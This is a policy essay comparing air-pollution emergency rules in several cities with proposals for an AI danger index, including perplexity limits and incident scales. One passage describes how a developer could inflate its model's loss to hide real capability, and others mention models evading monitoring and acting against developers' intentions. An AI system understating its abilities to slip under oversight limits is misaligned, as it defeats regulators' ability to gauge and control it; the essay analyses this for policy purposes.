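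They finished at about midnight and took the papers to the home of the federal judge, Sam Pointer, who signed the order at about 1 a.m. on 18 November. It aimed to eliminate nearly all emissions from all 23 companies but let them wind down over several hours to protect their equipment. Each plant had its own terms. U.S. Pipe and Foundry had to stop loading its cupolas, the furnaces in which foundries melt iron, and shut them down once the current batch was finished. U.S. Steel had to stop feeding its open hearth furnaces but could keep them hot. Between 2:30 and 5 a.m., government lawyers telephoned the companies one by one, finding some of the numbers in the phone book.

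According to the Birmingham group, the plants shut for a day. Before the court hearing scheduled for 9 a.m. on 19 November, the inversion began to move off and it rained. The particle level fell to 217, and the judge dissolved the order and dismissed the case at the government's request.

### Did the order clean the air?

The drop from 758 to 217 was 71 percent, but nobody can say how much of it the order caused, because rain and wind, which clear particles from the air, arrived within about a day of the shutdown. There was only one such episode, and no similar city nearby kept its mills running in the same weather for comparison.

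A simple model shows how badly the weather confuses the result. Treat the trapped air as a box:

hourly change in C = E ÷ V − r × C

Here C is the concentration of particles, E the amount emitted per hour, V the volume of the box, and r the share of the particles that leave or settle out each hour. A shutdown brings E towards zero, but the particles already in the air disappear only at the rate r, which is low in an inversion. Suppose every source stopped at 5 a.m., when the last phone calls ended, and 28 hours passed before the hearing. If r was 2 percent an hour, the level would have fallen from 758 to about 430, still above the alert level. If r was 5 percent, it would have fallen below 200 without any rain. Whether the order achieved everything or rather little therefore depends on a small difference in r that cannot be known.

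In the model, an order issued during an inversion works mostly by preventing further buildup of pollution, so it does much more good on the first day than on the third.

Better evidence on the mills came from the steel strike of July and August 1956. Robison, Chambers and Bates, in *Defining the Problem of Air Pollution in Metropolitan Birmingham, Alabama*, describe sampling at three places in the area during and after the strike. According to WBHM's *Air Quality*, a history from the local public radio station, the air held three times as many particles once the mills were running again. If that ratio held in 1971, the mills and the work that depended on them accounted for about two-thirds of the particles, and the mills were the right target. The order lasted little more than a day, though, so its effect may not have matched that of a strike lasting weeks.

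### The companies' complaint

The law professor Doug Rendleman criticised the government's conduct in *Legal Anatomy of an Air Pollution Emergency* (1972). As Walpole quotes him, the "major legal difficulty" was that the companies had no notice. Rendleman thought more careful procedure would have spared some of their lawyers' outrage. He also argued that a company that attends a hearing can correct the facts and help write an order its plant can follow. He wrote that the case could be seen as a midnight "dragnet", and counted lost production, lost wages, possible damage to equipment and tarnished corporate images among the hardships.

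Walpole replied that federal court rules expressly allow a judge to act without notice when delay would cause irreparable harm, and that the government did not know who the companies' lawyers were. He noted that the order covered the same 23 companies that had received the county's letter earlier that week. He added that nobody at the hearing had indicated that equipment had been damaged.

Walpole has the stronger legal argument, and Rendleman conceded that the order was lawful and the emergency grave. But a letter asking for help is not notice of a lawsuit, and Walpole's reply does not refute the point about drafting. Government lawyers wrote operating instructions for 23 industrial plants in one evening. They managed this partly because the county had a list of the big emitters and some phone numbers. The shutdown was also too short to expose mistakes.

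A standby plan addresses both men's concerns, because a plant that has agreed to one has already had notice and helped write the order. Birmingham drew the same conclusion, and Pate, Hardy and colleagues (1974) describe the local episode plans that followed in *First Use of the Federal Clean Air Act's Emergency Authority*.

### Section 303 and its uses

In Birmingham, EPA used its power under section 303 of the Clean Air Act. Adashek's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses* traces the section's wording from a 1967 predecessor to the present. Under the 1970 text, EPA could ask a federal court to stop emissions if it had evidence that one or more pollution sources presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to people's health and that state or local authorities had not acted.

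Congress strengthened the section twice. In 1977 it let EPA issue an order without a judge when a lawsuit would be too slow. The order lasted 24 hours, or 48 if EPA also sued, and a court could extend it. Companies that wilfully disobeyed risked fines of up to $5,000 a day. In 1990 Congress extended EPA's own orders to 60 days, plus another 14 if it sued within that time. It also added harm to public welfare and the environment to the grounds for acting, and removed the condition that state and local authorities had failed to act. EPA must still consult them, but it now only has to try to confirm its information.

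| | 1970 | 1977 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a cut | A court | A court, or EPA when a lawsuit is too slow | Same as 1977 |
| How long EPA's own order lasts | No such order | 24 hours, or 48 with a lawsuit | 60 days, plus 14 with a lawsuit |
| Must state and local authorities have failed to act? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm that counts | People's health | People's health | Public health or welfare, or the environment |

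EPA officials wanted Section 303 used more. In *Guidance on Use of Section 303 of the Clean Air Act*, Reich and Alushin told the agency's regional offices not to wait for injuries before acting under the 1977 version. A substantial risk was enough, even if the harm might take years to appear, as with a carcinogen. The emergency levels in the model rules were only a guide, and if the weather was worsening fast, an office should act before pollution reached those levels. States and cities were to act first, and EPA was to step in only if their efforts failed or they did nothing.

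Winning an injunction took more proof than issuing an EPA order. For an injunction, the government needed medical, meteorological and industrial experts, and could expect a judge to impose the lightest burden on the polluter that would work. For its own order, EPA needed only evidence that gave it reasonable grounds to believe the danger existed. By the time of the guidance, the government had asked for a restraining order under section 303 just once, in Birmingham.

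Adashek found 16 uses of EPA's emergency power between 1971 and 2023, though the list may not be complete. Birmingham is the only case in which EPA acted against many companies because of bad air across a region. Each of the other 15 concerned a single company or site. In 1994 EPA told a chemical plant in Arizona to stop manufacturing after releases of hydrogen sulfide had put people in hospital. In 1997 it closed a refinery site where children were playing in asbestos. In 2014 it made a frozen dessert company remove about 2,000 pounds of ammonia from its freezers. In 2021 it halted a refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after oil droplets had rained on nearby residents.

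Several things probably explain why officials have used the federal emergency power for accidents and neglected sites. The air has become cleaner, and states now have their own episode plans. It is also easier to prove a case against one plant with one leak than to divide the blame for polluted air among 23 firms.

### The Denka case

The government tried to use section 303 against a slower danger and failed. Denka Performance Elastomer made neoprene, a synthetic rubber, at a plant in St. John the Baptist Parish, Louisiana. The process released chloroprene, which EPA classified in 2010 as likely to cause cancer in people. Adashek's list describes an EPA order to Denka, but the court record shows a lawsuit.

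The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC* describes a federal suit over a plant's emissions. The government sued on 28 February 2023, citing pollutant concentrations near the plant of up to 14 times the level EPA recommended. Three weeks later it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to cut emissions while the case went on. Denka argued that its emissions meant a cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 for somebody who breathed them all day, every day, for 70 years, and that this was not an "imminent" danger. The court put off the injunction hearing until the full trial, which did not take place, and never granted the injunction.

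In March 2025 the new administration dropped the case. The Justice Department linked the decision to President Trump's order against diversity programmes and objected that the suit had been part of an "environmental justice" effort. It also made the legal argument that the complaint alleged only a slightly higher risk after long exposure and no breach of any air quality standard. The court closed the case on 10 March. Two months later, Denka announced that it was suspending production at the plant indefinitely.

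Birmingham's companies were under an order within about seven hours of EPA's request, while Denka, in Louisiana, was still under none after two years. Politics ended the Louisiana case, but it had already stalled over what "imminent" means. Birmingham's monitors had shown pollution above 700 for two days, whereas the danger in Louisiana was a lifetime probability based on disputed science. An emergency power over AI with similar wording would work best for sudden, visible harm and would face Denka's objection whenever the danger was a probability that experts still disputed.

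### Schemes that order cuts routinely

To avoid improvising, several places have written rules that require polluters to cut emissions as soon as measured or forecast pollution reaches a set level.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who must cut |
|---|---|---|
| Mon Valley, near Pittsburgh | Fine particles exceed the 24-hour federal standard (35 µg/m³) and are likely to stay there | 17 industrial plants |
| San Joaquin Valley, California | Forecast of fine particles above a set concentration | Households that burn wood, with exemptions |
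| Santiago, Chile | PM10 of 195 µg/m³ (alert), 240 (pre-emergency) or 330 (emergency), usually on a forecast | Drivers, listed factories, households that burn wood |
| Delhi, India | Index of 201, 301, 401 or above 450, as set in 2022 | Builders, drivers, industry, and at the top stages schools and offices |
| Beijing, China | Forecast of a high index over several days | Drivers, factories, building sites |

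### The Mon Valley

Inversions have long been deadly in the industrial Monongahela River valley, south-east of Pittsburgh. The Donora smog of 1948 killed 20 people. *Same as It Ever Was*, by Pittsburgh's Group Against Smog and Pollution (not the Birmingham GASP), recounts an EPA study that attributed 14 excess deaths to another episode in November 1975. EPA found that the county could not respond properly because polluters' standby plans were inadequate or missing. U.S. Steel, the valley's biggest polluter, had no approved plan for parts of its works. The Pittsburgh group complained at the time that officials should not have to "beg and plead" for cuts in an emergency. Jefferson County had done that four years earlier.

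More than 40 years later, the county's rules still had no alert level for fine particles, and neither did the federal model. In September 2021, after another long spell of bad air led to calls for action, Allegheny County adopted the Mon Valley Air Pollution Episode Rule. The county health department issues a watch when it forecasts that fine particles will exceed the federal standard, and plants prepare. If the 24-hour average exceeds the standard, the department issues a warning and the plants must carry out their plans. That trigger is almost exactly where the orange band starts, so in this case a binding duty begins at roughly the level where the public advice turns to sensitive groups.

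The rule covers more than the largest polluters. It applies to every source that is "major" for fine particles, or would be major without a legal cap on its emissions, and to any source whose permits allow at least 6.5 tons of fine particles or 10 tons of PM10 a year (Justia 2024, reproducing EPA's notice on the scheme). Each must submit a plan with separate procedures for a watch and for a warning.

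The county approved ten of the first 16 plans and rejected six, including those for two U.S. Steel plants, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2022) reported. The company had offered to cut particle emissions from its Clairton coke works, where it bakes coal into fuel for blast furnaces, by an estimated 3 percent. The county called that too little, and an email from the Pittsburgh group GASP mentioned possible fines of $25,000 a day. PublicSource, a local news organisation, obtained a later estimate for Clairton of 11.9 to 19.3 percent. If the two estimates are comparable, the county's refusal made the cut about four to six times as large, months before anyone needed the plan.

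The pledged cuts remain modest, at an estimated 3.9 percent for U.S. Steel's Edgar Thomson works and 0.69 percent for its Irvin works. If Clairton supplied half of the fine particles in the valley on a day with 45 µg/m³, its promised cut would remove 3 to 4 µg/m³, leaving the air above the standard. The county accurately describes its aim as "peak shaving".

It is hard to tell whether the plants make even these cuts. After the first seven warnings, PublicSource found that companies had to keep records of what they did but did not have to submit them. The department had U.S. Steel's records for one of the five warnings in 2022. Those records described longer coking times and idled ovens at Clairton, and fewer truck trips and more dust control at Edgar Thomson. The department had not requested records for the other four warnings, and it judged compliance from the plants' twice-yearly reports.

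The effect on the air is even harder to isolate, for the same reason as in Birmingham. Fine particles fall after every warning because every inversion eventually breaks. The department planned to model what each episode would have looked like without the cuts, but seven episodes are a small sample. U.S. Steel has also said that it often starts its measures before the county issues a watch or warning, which would help the valley but make the rule's effect harder to measure. Breathe Project's *Temperature inversion impacts and ACHD's Mon Valley Pollution Episode Rule*, from a local campaign, says that the rule's effectiveness is hard to assess until the county reports on its use. It cites an analysis by John Graham of the Clean Air Task Force, who found that inversions magnify the contribution of local sources such as Clairton. His finding supports targeting those sources but doesn't show how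 much the rule improves the air.

On 16 July 2026, the Allegheny County Health Department (2026) warned polluters to cut emissions, at the same time as a maroon air quality warning went out to the public. If wildfire smoke was the main cause of the pollution, as it was in Indiana that day, cuts at the plants could have made little difference. WPXI's *Certain Allegheny County companies warned to reduce emissions until air quality improves* (2026) reported another warning on 18 November. The department has little room to delay these warnings because a measured average triggers them.

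In December 2026 U.S. Steel was appealing $2.4 million in fines for pollution at Clairton (Frazier, 2026, *US Steel is appealing $2.4 m air pollution fines*). Those fines concern ordinary emission limits, not the episode rule, but the company would presumably appeal fines under the episode rule too.

### Wood fires in California

Some air districts in the western United States ban wood fires on winter days with bad air. These bans are unusual because they legally bind households. California's San Joaquin Valley has had its rule in its present form since 2003. When the pollution forecast passes the threshold, people there may not light fireplaces or stoves unless wood is their only source of heat or their area has no natural gas.

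*Effectiveness of a Residential Wood Burning Regulation* (Yap and Garcia, 2015) compared the three winters before the rule with the three after it. Fine particles fell by 12 percent across the valley and by 15 percent in its cities. Among people aged 65 and over, hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease fell by 7 percent, and those for coronary heart disease by 16 percent.

In a before-and-after comparison, improvements that would have happened anyway, for example from cleaner trucks, can look like effects of the rule. But pollution fell more in cities, where most homes have gas and so fall under the ban, which is some evidence that the rule helped. The result is surprising because inspectors can enforce the rule only by driving around and looking for smoke. Perhaps people comply because most households with a gas furnace give up very little when they skip a fire. The exemptions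 keep the ban from leaving people cold, but they also let some of the smokiest homes keep burning wood.

The valley's regulators also made the threshold stricter. The ban originally began at a forecast of 65 µg/m³. They lowered that to 30 in 2008 and, for older and dirtier stoves, to 20 in 2014. Owners of registered cleaner stoves could keep burning up to 65. That gave households a reason to replace their stoves, so the temporary bans also encouraged a permanent improvement.

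### Santiago's episode days

Santiago lies in a basin below the Andes and has temperature inversions throughout the southern winter. Since the 1990s, officials have declared pollution episodes of three grades. As the grade rises, they ban more cars from the road based on the last digit of their number plates, order listed factories to stop, and prohibit wood heating.

In *Effects of Short-Term Measures to Curb Air Pollution*, Mullins and Bharadwaj (2015) matched each episode day with days of similar weather and pollution from before the scheme existed, then compared what happened next. PM10 was about a fifth lower after a declaration than it would otherwise have been, and fewer older people died in the following days.

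The matching removes much of the problem that rain caused in Birmingham, since both groups of days had similar weather. But the city may have changed in other ways between the two periods. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the factory closures from those of the driving ban, or either of them from the effect of people choosing to stay indoors, which could lower deaths without any change in the air.

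The driving ban was probably not the main contributor. De Grange and Troncoso (2011), in *Impacts of vehicle restrictions on urban transport flows*, found that the extra restrictions on pre-emergency days cut car use by 5.5 percent. Metro ridership rose by about 3 percent and bus use did not change. The ban was compulsory for a share of the city's cars, yet it achieved only a little more than the 3 to 3.5 percent from the Bay Area's voluntary campaign. Drivers can get around a ban by using a second car or travelling at another hour, while a listed factory has fewer ways to avoid an order.

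### Delhi: stages tied to the index

Delhi has gone furthest in tying binding orders to a public index. Each stage of its Graded Response Action Plan, in force since 2017, corresponds to a range on India's air quality index, which has different breakpoints from the American one. In the 2022 version, Stage I began at 201, Stage II at 301, Stage III at 401 and Stage IV above 450. The early stages deal mainly with dust, open burning and diesel generators. Stage III stops most building work and keeps older cars off the road, and Stage IV bars most trucks from entering the city.

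Officials were slow to act in November 2024, even though the measures were tied to fixed index levels and the 2022 version told them to act on forecasts up to three days ahead. The index passed 400 on the 13th, but the Commission for Air Quality Management did not bring Stage III into force until the morning of the 15th. Stage IV followed on the 18th. The Supreme Court of India, which was already overseeing the city's pollution case, asked why the commission had waited for the air to get worse. It ordered the commission to keep Stage IV in place until the court allowed it to be relaxed, even if the index fell below 450.

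The court also sent lawyers to the roads into Delhi to see whether the police were turning trucks away, and they found that the checks were inconsistent. Construction workers, who had little money to spare, lost their pay whenever building stopped, and the court told the state governments to compensate them from a welfare fund that builders pay into.

Pressure from a court has pushed Delhi's scheme towards earlier action. In December 2024 the court let the commission relax the measures but told it to impose Stage III at 350 and Stage IV at 400 in future. In November 2025 the commission revised the scheme and moved some measures to earlier stages. For example, letting offices run with half their staff at home moved from Stage IV to Stage III, and staggered office hours moved from Stage III to Stage II.

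There is little evidence that Delhi's plan cleans the air. It applies in the season when the wind is weakest and smoke drifts in from crop stubble burning in neighbouring states, where the city has no authority. The best-studied measure is the "odd-even" scheme of 2016, which let cars drive only on alternate days. *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India* (Greenstone and colleagues, 2017) found that the scheme lowered fine-particle levels in January but had no detectable effect when repeated in April. January's still air holds exhaust near the ground, while April's warmer air disperses it.

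### Beijing's red alerts

Beijing's air pollution alerts have four colour-coded levels. At the highest, red, officials take about half the city's cars off the road, stop outdoor building work, and order factories to cut or halt production. The city declared its first red alert on 7 December 2015, after a public outcry. The smog had been considerably worse a week earlier, but officials had stayed at orange, the level below. They said the forecast did not meet the requirement for red, which was at least three days of heavy pollution.

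The city credited the alerts with lower emissions, but the agency that ran them estimated the benefit itself, using models of what the air would otherwise have been. Factories and builders lost output during the shutdowns, and many parents had to find childcare at a day's notice when schools closed.

In February 2016 Beijing announced that a red alert, which had required a forecast index above 200 for three days, would now require one above 200 for four days, 300 for two, or 500 for one. Officials said they were bringing the capital into line with neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, which made sense because smog crosses city limits. The new rules would also catch short, extreme episodes that the old ones missed. But they made a red alert less likely during ordinary long spells of bad air, two months after the first alerts had shown how disruptive an alert was. The same government set the threshold,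 made the forecast and answered for the economic cost, so outsiders could not tell how much of the change was made for technical reasons.

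## What could an AI danger index measure?

Beijing's officials could change the threshold for a red alert, but residents could still check the monitors' readings. A tiered scheme for AI would need its own readings. Four properties make air quality readings usable as a trigger.

Public agencies, not the polluters, run the air monitors. Researchers have linked pollutant concentrations to illness well enough to set the AQI's breakpoints, though EPA has had to revise them. The readings rise and fall within days, as they did in Birmingham. They are also local, so Pittsburgh's health department can order emissions cuts in the Mon Valley without restricting the rest of Pennsylvania.

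Independent monitors make it harder for a polluter to hide the danger, and officials can use the link between air pollution and illness to set thresholds. An order can end when the reading falls, and it burdens few people because the pollution is local. No candidate measure of AI danger has all four of these properties.

| Candidate | Independent monitors | Known link from dose to harm | Rises and falls within days | Local values |
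|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability measures | Rare; developers mostly test their own models | Weak | No; the best score only rises | No |
| Grades of company conduct | Yes, though companies supply some evidence | Untested | No; grades appear twice a year | By company |
| Incident severity scales | Few; developers hold much of the evidence | Direct, since the scale rates harm itself | Yes, for sudden events | Often, by country |
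| Counts of present harm | Some | Direct, but AI's share is unclear | Yes | Often, by product or country |

### Perplexity as a yardstick

AI companies' own safety policies already set thresholds on what a model can do, usually with a separate test for each danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a single number that all developers could share.

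A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A probability of one in three would give a perplexity of 3, so lower is better. Researchers often report the loss instead, which carries the same information.

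Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt "common limits" on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

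Perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, has advantages as a measure. It still separates one generation of models from the next, whereas models have solved many of the benchmarks that researchers once used to track progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lower loss has gone along with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A number is also harder to argue with than a company's written case that its model is safe.

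### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious problem with using loss is that it reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and developers reward good results. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing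 the more capable o3.

OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the curve barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period in the later stage of training. For most of that time, a perplexity index would have stayed yellow while the models became much more capable. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the index would capture more of the recent progress.

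Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

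A developer could also raise its model's loss more subtly, by training it to give rare symbols too little probability. If those symbols make up 1 percent of the tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion instead of one in two, the loss rises by about 0.2 and perplexity by 22 percent, but a user who never needs those symbols notices nothing. Larsen and colleagues think that outside auditors who read the training code and data could catch crude versions of this trick. They are less sure about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

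His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the scores for OpenAI's models support the first objection regardless of Anthropic's motive.

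Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited. If somebody then broke or relaxed the limit, progress could jump. They still favour the proposal, because even an incomplete limit would gain time and could be tightened later. They want a third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki did not name one.

The AQI suggests a partial answer to Kaplan. It reports only the worst pollutant, so a city's low ozone reading cannot offset a high soot reading. Kaplan wants developers to track loss, a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. If a public body published the worst of those four, a company that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would gain little. But someone would have to decide what level of loss is as alarming as a given speedup in research, and no study of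 harm supports such comparisons. Pachocki listed distance from practical safety tests among the weaknesses of his measure.

### Who would take the readings?

Developers calculate almost all these numbers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs voluntarily, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve much of this with a shared test set.

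AI companies have begun to give outside inspectors access, but on the companies' terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

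That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, and it doesn't apply to air monitoring, because soot readings don't help anyone build a better refinery. An AI index might therefore have to publish a band without the measurements behind it, as METR published conclusions without much of the evidence. The public would then have to trust the AI inspectors, whereas Pittsburgh residents can compare an air quality warning with the monitor's readings.

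In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. These evaluators would be the closest thing to independent monitors, but a company can usually end access it has granted voluntarily.

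### Why a capability band might never be lifted

Suppose a public body solved the problems of comparison and access, and raised the national band from yellow to orange when the best model passed some score. The band would have no obvious way to return to yellow, because the best score so far cannot fall. That score has also been rising faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on Epoch's capability index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024.

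An index that covered only models now in service would fall if a developer withdrew its most capable one. The drop would rarely mean much for long, because nothing removes an AI capability the way wind clears air pollution. The developer would still know how to build the model, its competitors would probably be close behind, and copies of any open-weight model would stay in circulation.

Protection can improve. If software companies fix the flaws that a model can find, or developers get better at spotting misuse, the same capability becomes less dangerous. A band could fall if it were based on capability minus protection, but that requires a second measurement, and protection is harder to measure than capability. Pachocki's proposal has the same gap, because his limits would rise only once monitoring reached a milestone that the industry has not defined.

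People would stop responding to a permanent orange band, which is the problem state agencies feared when they objected to frequent red days in 1999. Visitors to the Los Angeles zoo had stopped responding to smog alerts by the third day in a row. A year of orange would presumably weaken the response even more, though nobody has tested that for AI.

### Grades for companies

An index could grade company conduct, and such grades can go down as well as up. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google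 DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the winter edition, Meta had risen from D to D+ and xAI had fallen from D to F.

The panel does not work for the companies, so its grades are more independent than most capability scores. But the grades are averages of expert opinion, with weights that each reviewer chooses. Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. For example, a company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

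The larger problem is that these grades measure a company's conduct, not the danger of its models. The same report describes Anthropic's Mythos model as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. The company with the best grade had therefore built one of the most dangerous models, while Mistral, with the worst grade, had nothing comparable. A traffic-light rating for each company might help a bank choose a supplier, much as hygiene ratings help diners choose a restaurant. But officials could not use it to tell whether this week was more dangerous than last, because the next edition would be six months away.

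### Incidents and slow harm

Incident scales come closer to an episode trigger, because they rate events as they happen. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how such rules perform. It develops eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases, some real and some structured scenarios.

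Reviewers apply the criteria in sequence, first asking whether AI was a cause. Some events then escalate at once, even without proven harm: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the parameters that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. For other events, reviewers look for related incidents and rate the harm on a five-level scale, where level 4 is severe and level 5 catastrophic. They then consider whether the harm is crossing borders, whether it is reversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share.

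The rules escalated five of the ten cases, triggered a lower-level alert for two, and discarded three. They handled sudden events well, immediately escalating a state-sponsored hacking operation that used AI.

Slow harms spread over a large population were harder to rate. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would reach a severe rating. The researchers' framework escalated this case only because one of its criteria let reviewers judge related events together. The framework escalated sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok for the same reason. At their peak, users were producing about 6,700 images an hour without the subjects' consent.

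Even then, the scale fit the cases badly. Neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm, because the descriptions of severe harm don't cover emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining those scores. The escalation therefore seems to have depended more on the researchers' judgment of the total harm than on the published scale. The AQI has the same gap because it counts only the worst pollutant.

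Existing AI laws would miss patterns of smaller harms. Gomez and colleagues found that California's AI safety law, SB 53, judges incidents one at a time, and that the European Union's AI Act has no working method for detecting patterns. The California law sets clear thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, which exclude moderate harm. It also counts the theft of a model's weights only if death, injury or property damage follows. An air quality rule written that way would cover a refinery's emissions only after they had harmed someone.

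Clustering does not fully solve the problem of slow harm, because a constant, international harm would trigger the rules permanently. The researchers propose borrowing from banks, which compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses pass a set tolerance. Under such a rule, 0.07 percent of users would be the baseline and would not trigger an alert. If the tolerance were 0.10 percent, an alert would begin when roughly 200,000 more people a week showed the signs, assuming the same number of users.

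An index that allows for a tolerance would rise and fall, unlike one that measures capability. It would also treat 500,000 people at risk as normal, so it could only supplement permanent safeguards. Air regulators similarly use an annual standard for everyday pollution and episode plans for spikes.

The data for an index would also be hard to collect. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that only intelligence agencies and journalists found some covert influence campaigns, which left no sign in any developer's systems. Few governments could routinely collect reports of such incidents. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

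### Counting harm directly

A public body could also count what is going wrong instead of measuring what AI can do. Software flaws are the most promising case because a working system for tracking them already exists. Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a companion order requires civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline. Because evidence of exploitation triggers a binding duty, this system is closer to an episode rule than anything now in use for AI.

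The weekly number of new entries can rise and fall, and officials could break it down by product or industry. However, the catalogue does not show whether AI found the flaw or carried out the attack, and a surge might reflect better reporting or one busy criminal group. The count is also more like a tally of asthma admissions than an air monitor's reading, because it records harm that has already happened. Officials who wait for it cannot prevent the first cases. That delay matters less for harms that build up over weeks, where early victims can warn others, than for a single catastrophic event.

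### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal of November 2026, would instead have government define a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop these with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, as supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants.

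The proposal responds to the complaint that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous. It draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Neither tracks daily conditions as the AQI does. The Energy Department categorizes a site by how far the damage from an accident could reach, which depends largely on how much radioactive material the site holds. A laboratory working on Ebola needs the highest biosafety level whether or not there is an outbreak.

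That makes hazard levels a better match for capability than colour bands. Nobody expects a biosafety level to drop next week, so an AI hazard level that never fell would not seem faulty. The safeguards for each level would be permanent conditions for running the model, and temporary cuts would need some other trigger. The scheme would still need a test to assign each model the right level. This is harder than weighing radioactive material, because a model's measured ability to help with a cyberattack depends on which tests examiners choose and how hard they try to draw the ability out.

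### Colours without a measurement

The United States has already tried a public danger scale that was not based on measurements. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System through Homeland Security Presidential Directive 3. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The Attorney General set the level at first, and the Secretary of Homeland Security took over in 2003. The directive required officials to consider how credible, specific and imminent a threat was, whether other information corroborated it, and how grave an attack would be, but it gave no formula or thresholds. Federal agencies had to prepare and carry out protective measures for each level, while states, cities and companies could choose whether to follow.

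The system began at yellow and never went lower. Between September 2002 and December 2003 officials raised the whole country to orange five times, for ten days to a month each time. After that they raised the level only for particular sectors. These were financial institutions in and around New York and Washington in August 2004, public transport after the London bombings of July 2005, and aviation in August 2006, when British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. They put flights from Britain to the United States at red for three days, the only time that colour was used. Aviation then stayed at orange and the rest of the country at yellow until the system ended in 2011, more than four and a half years later.

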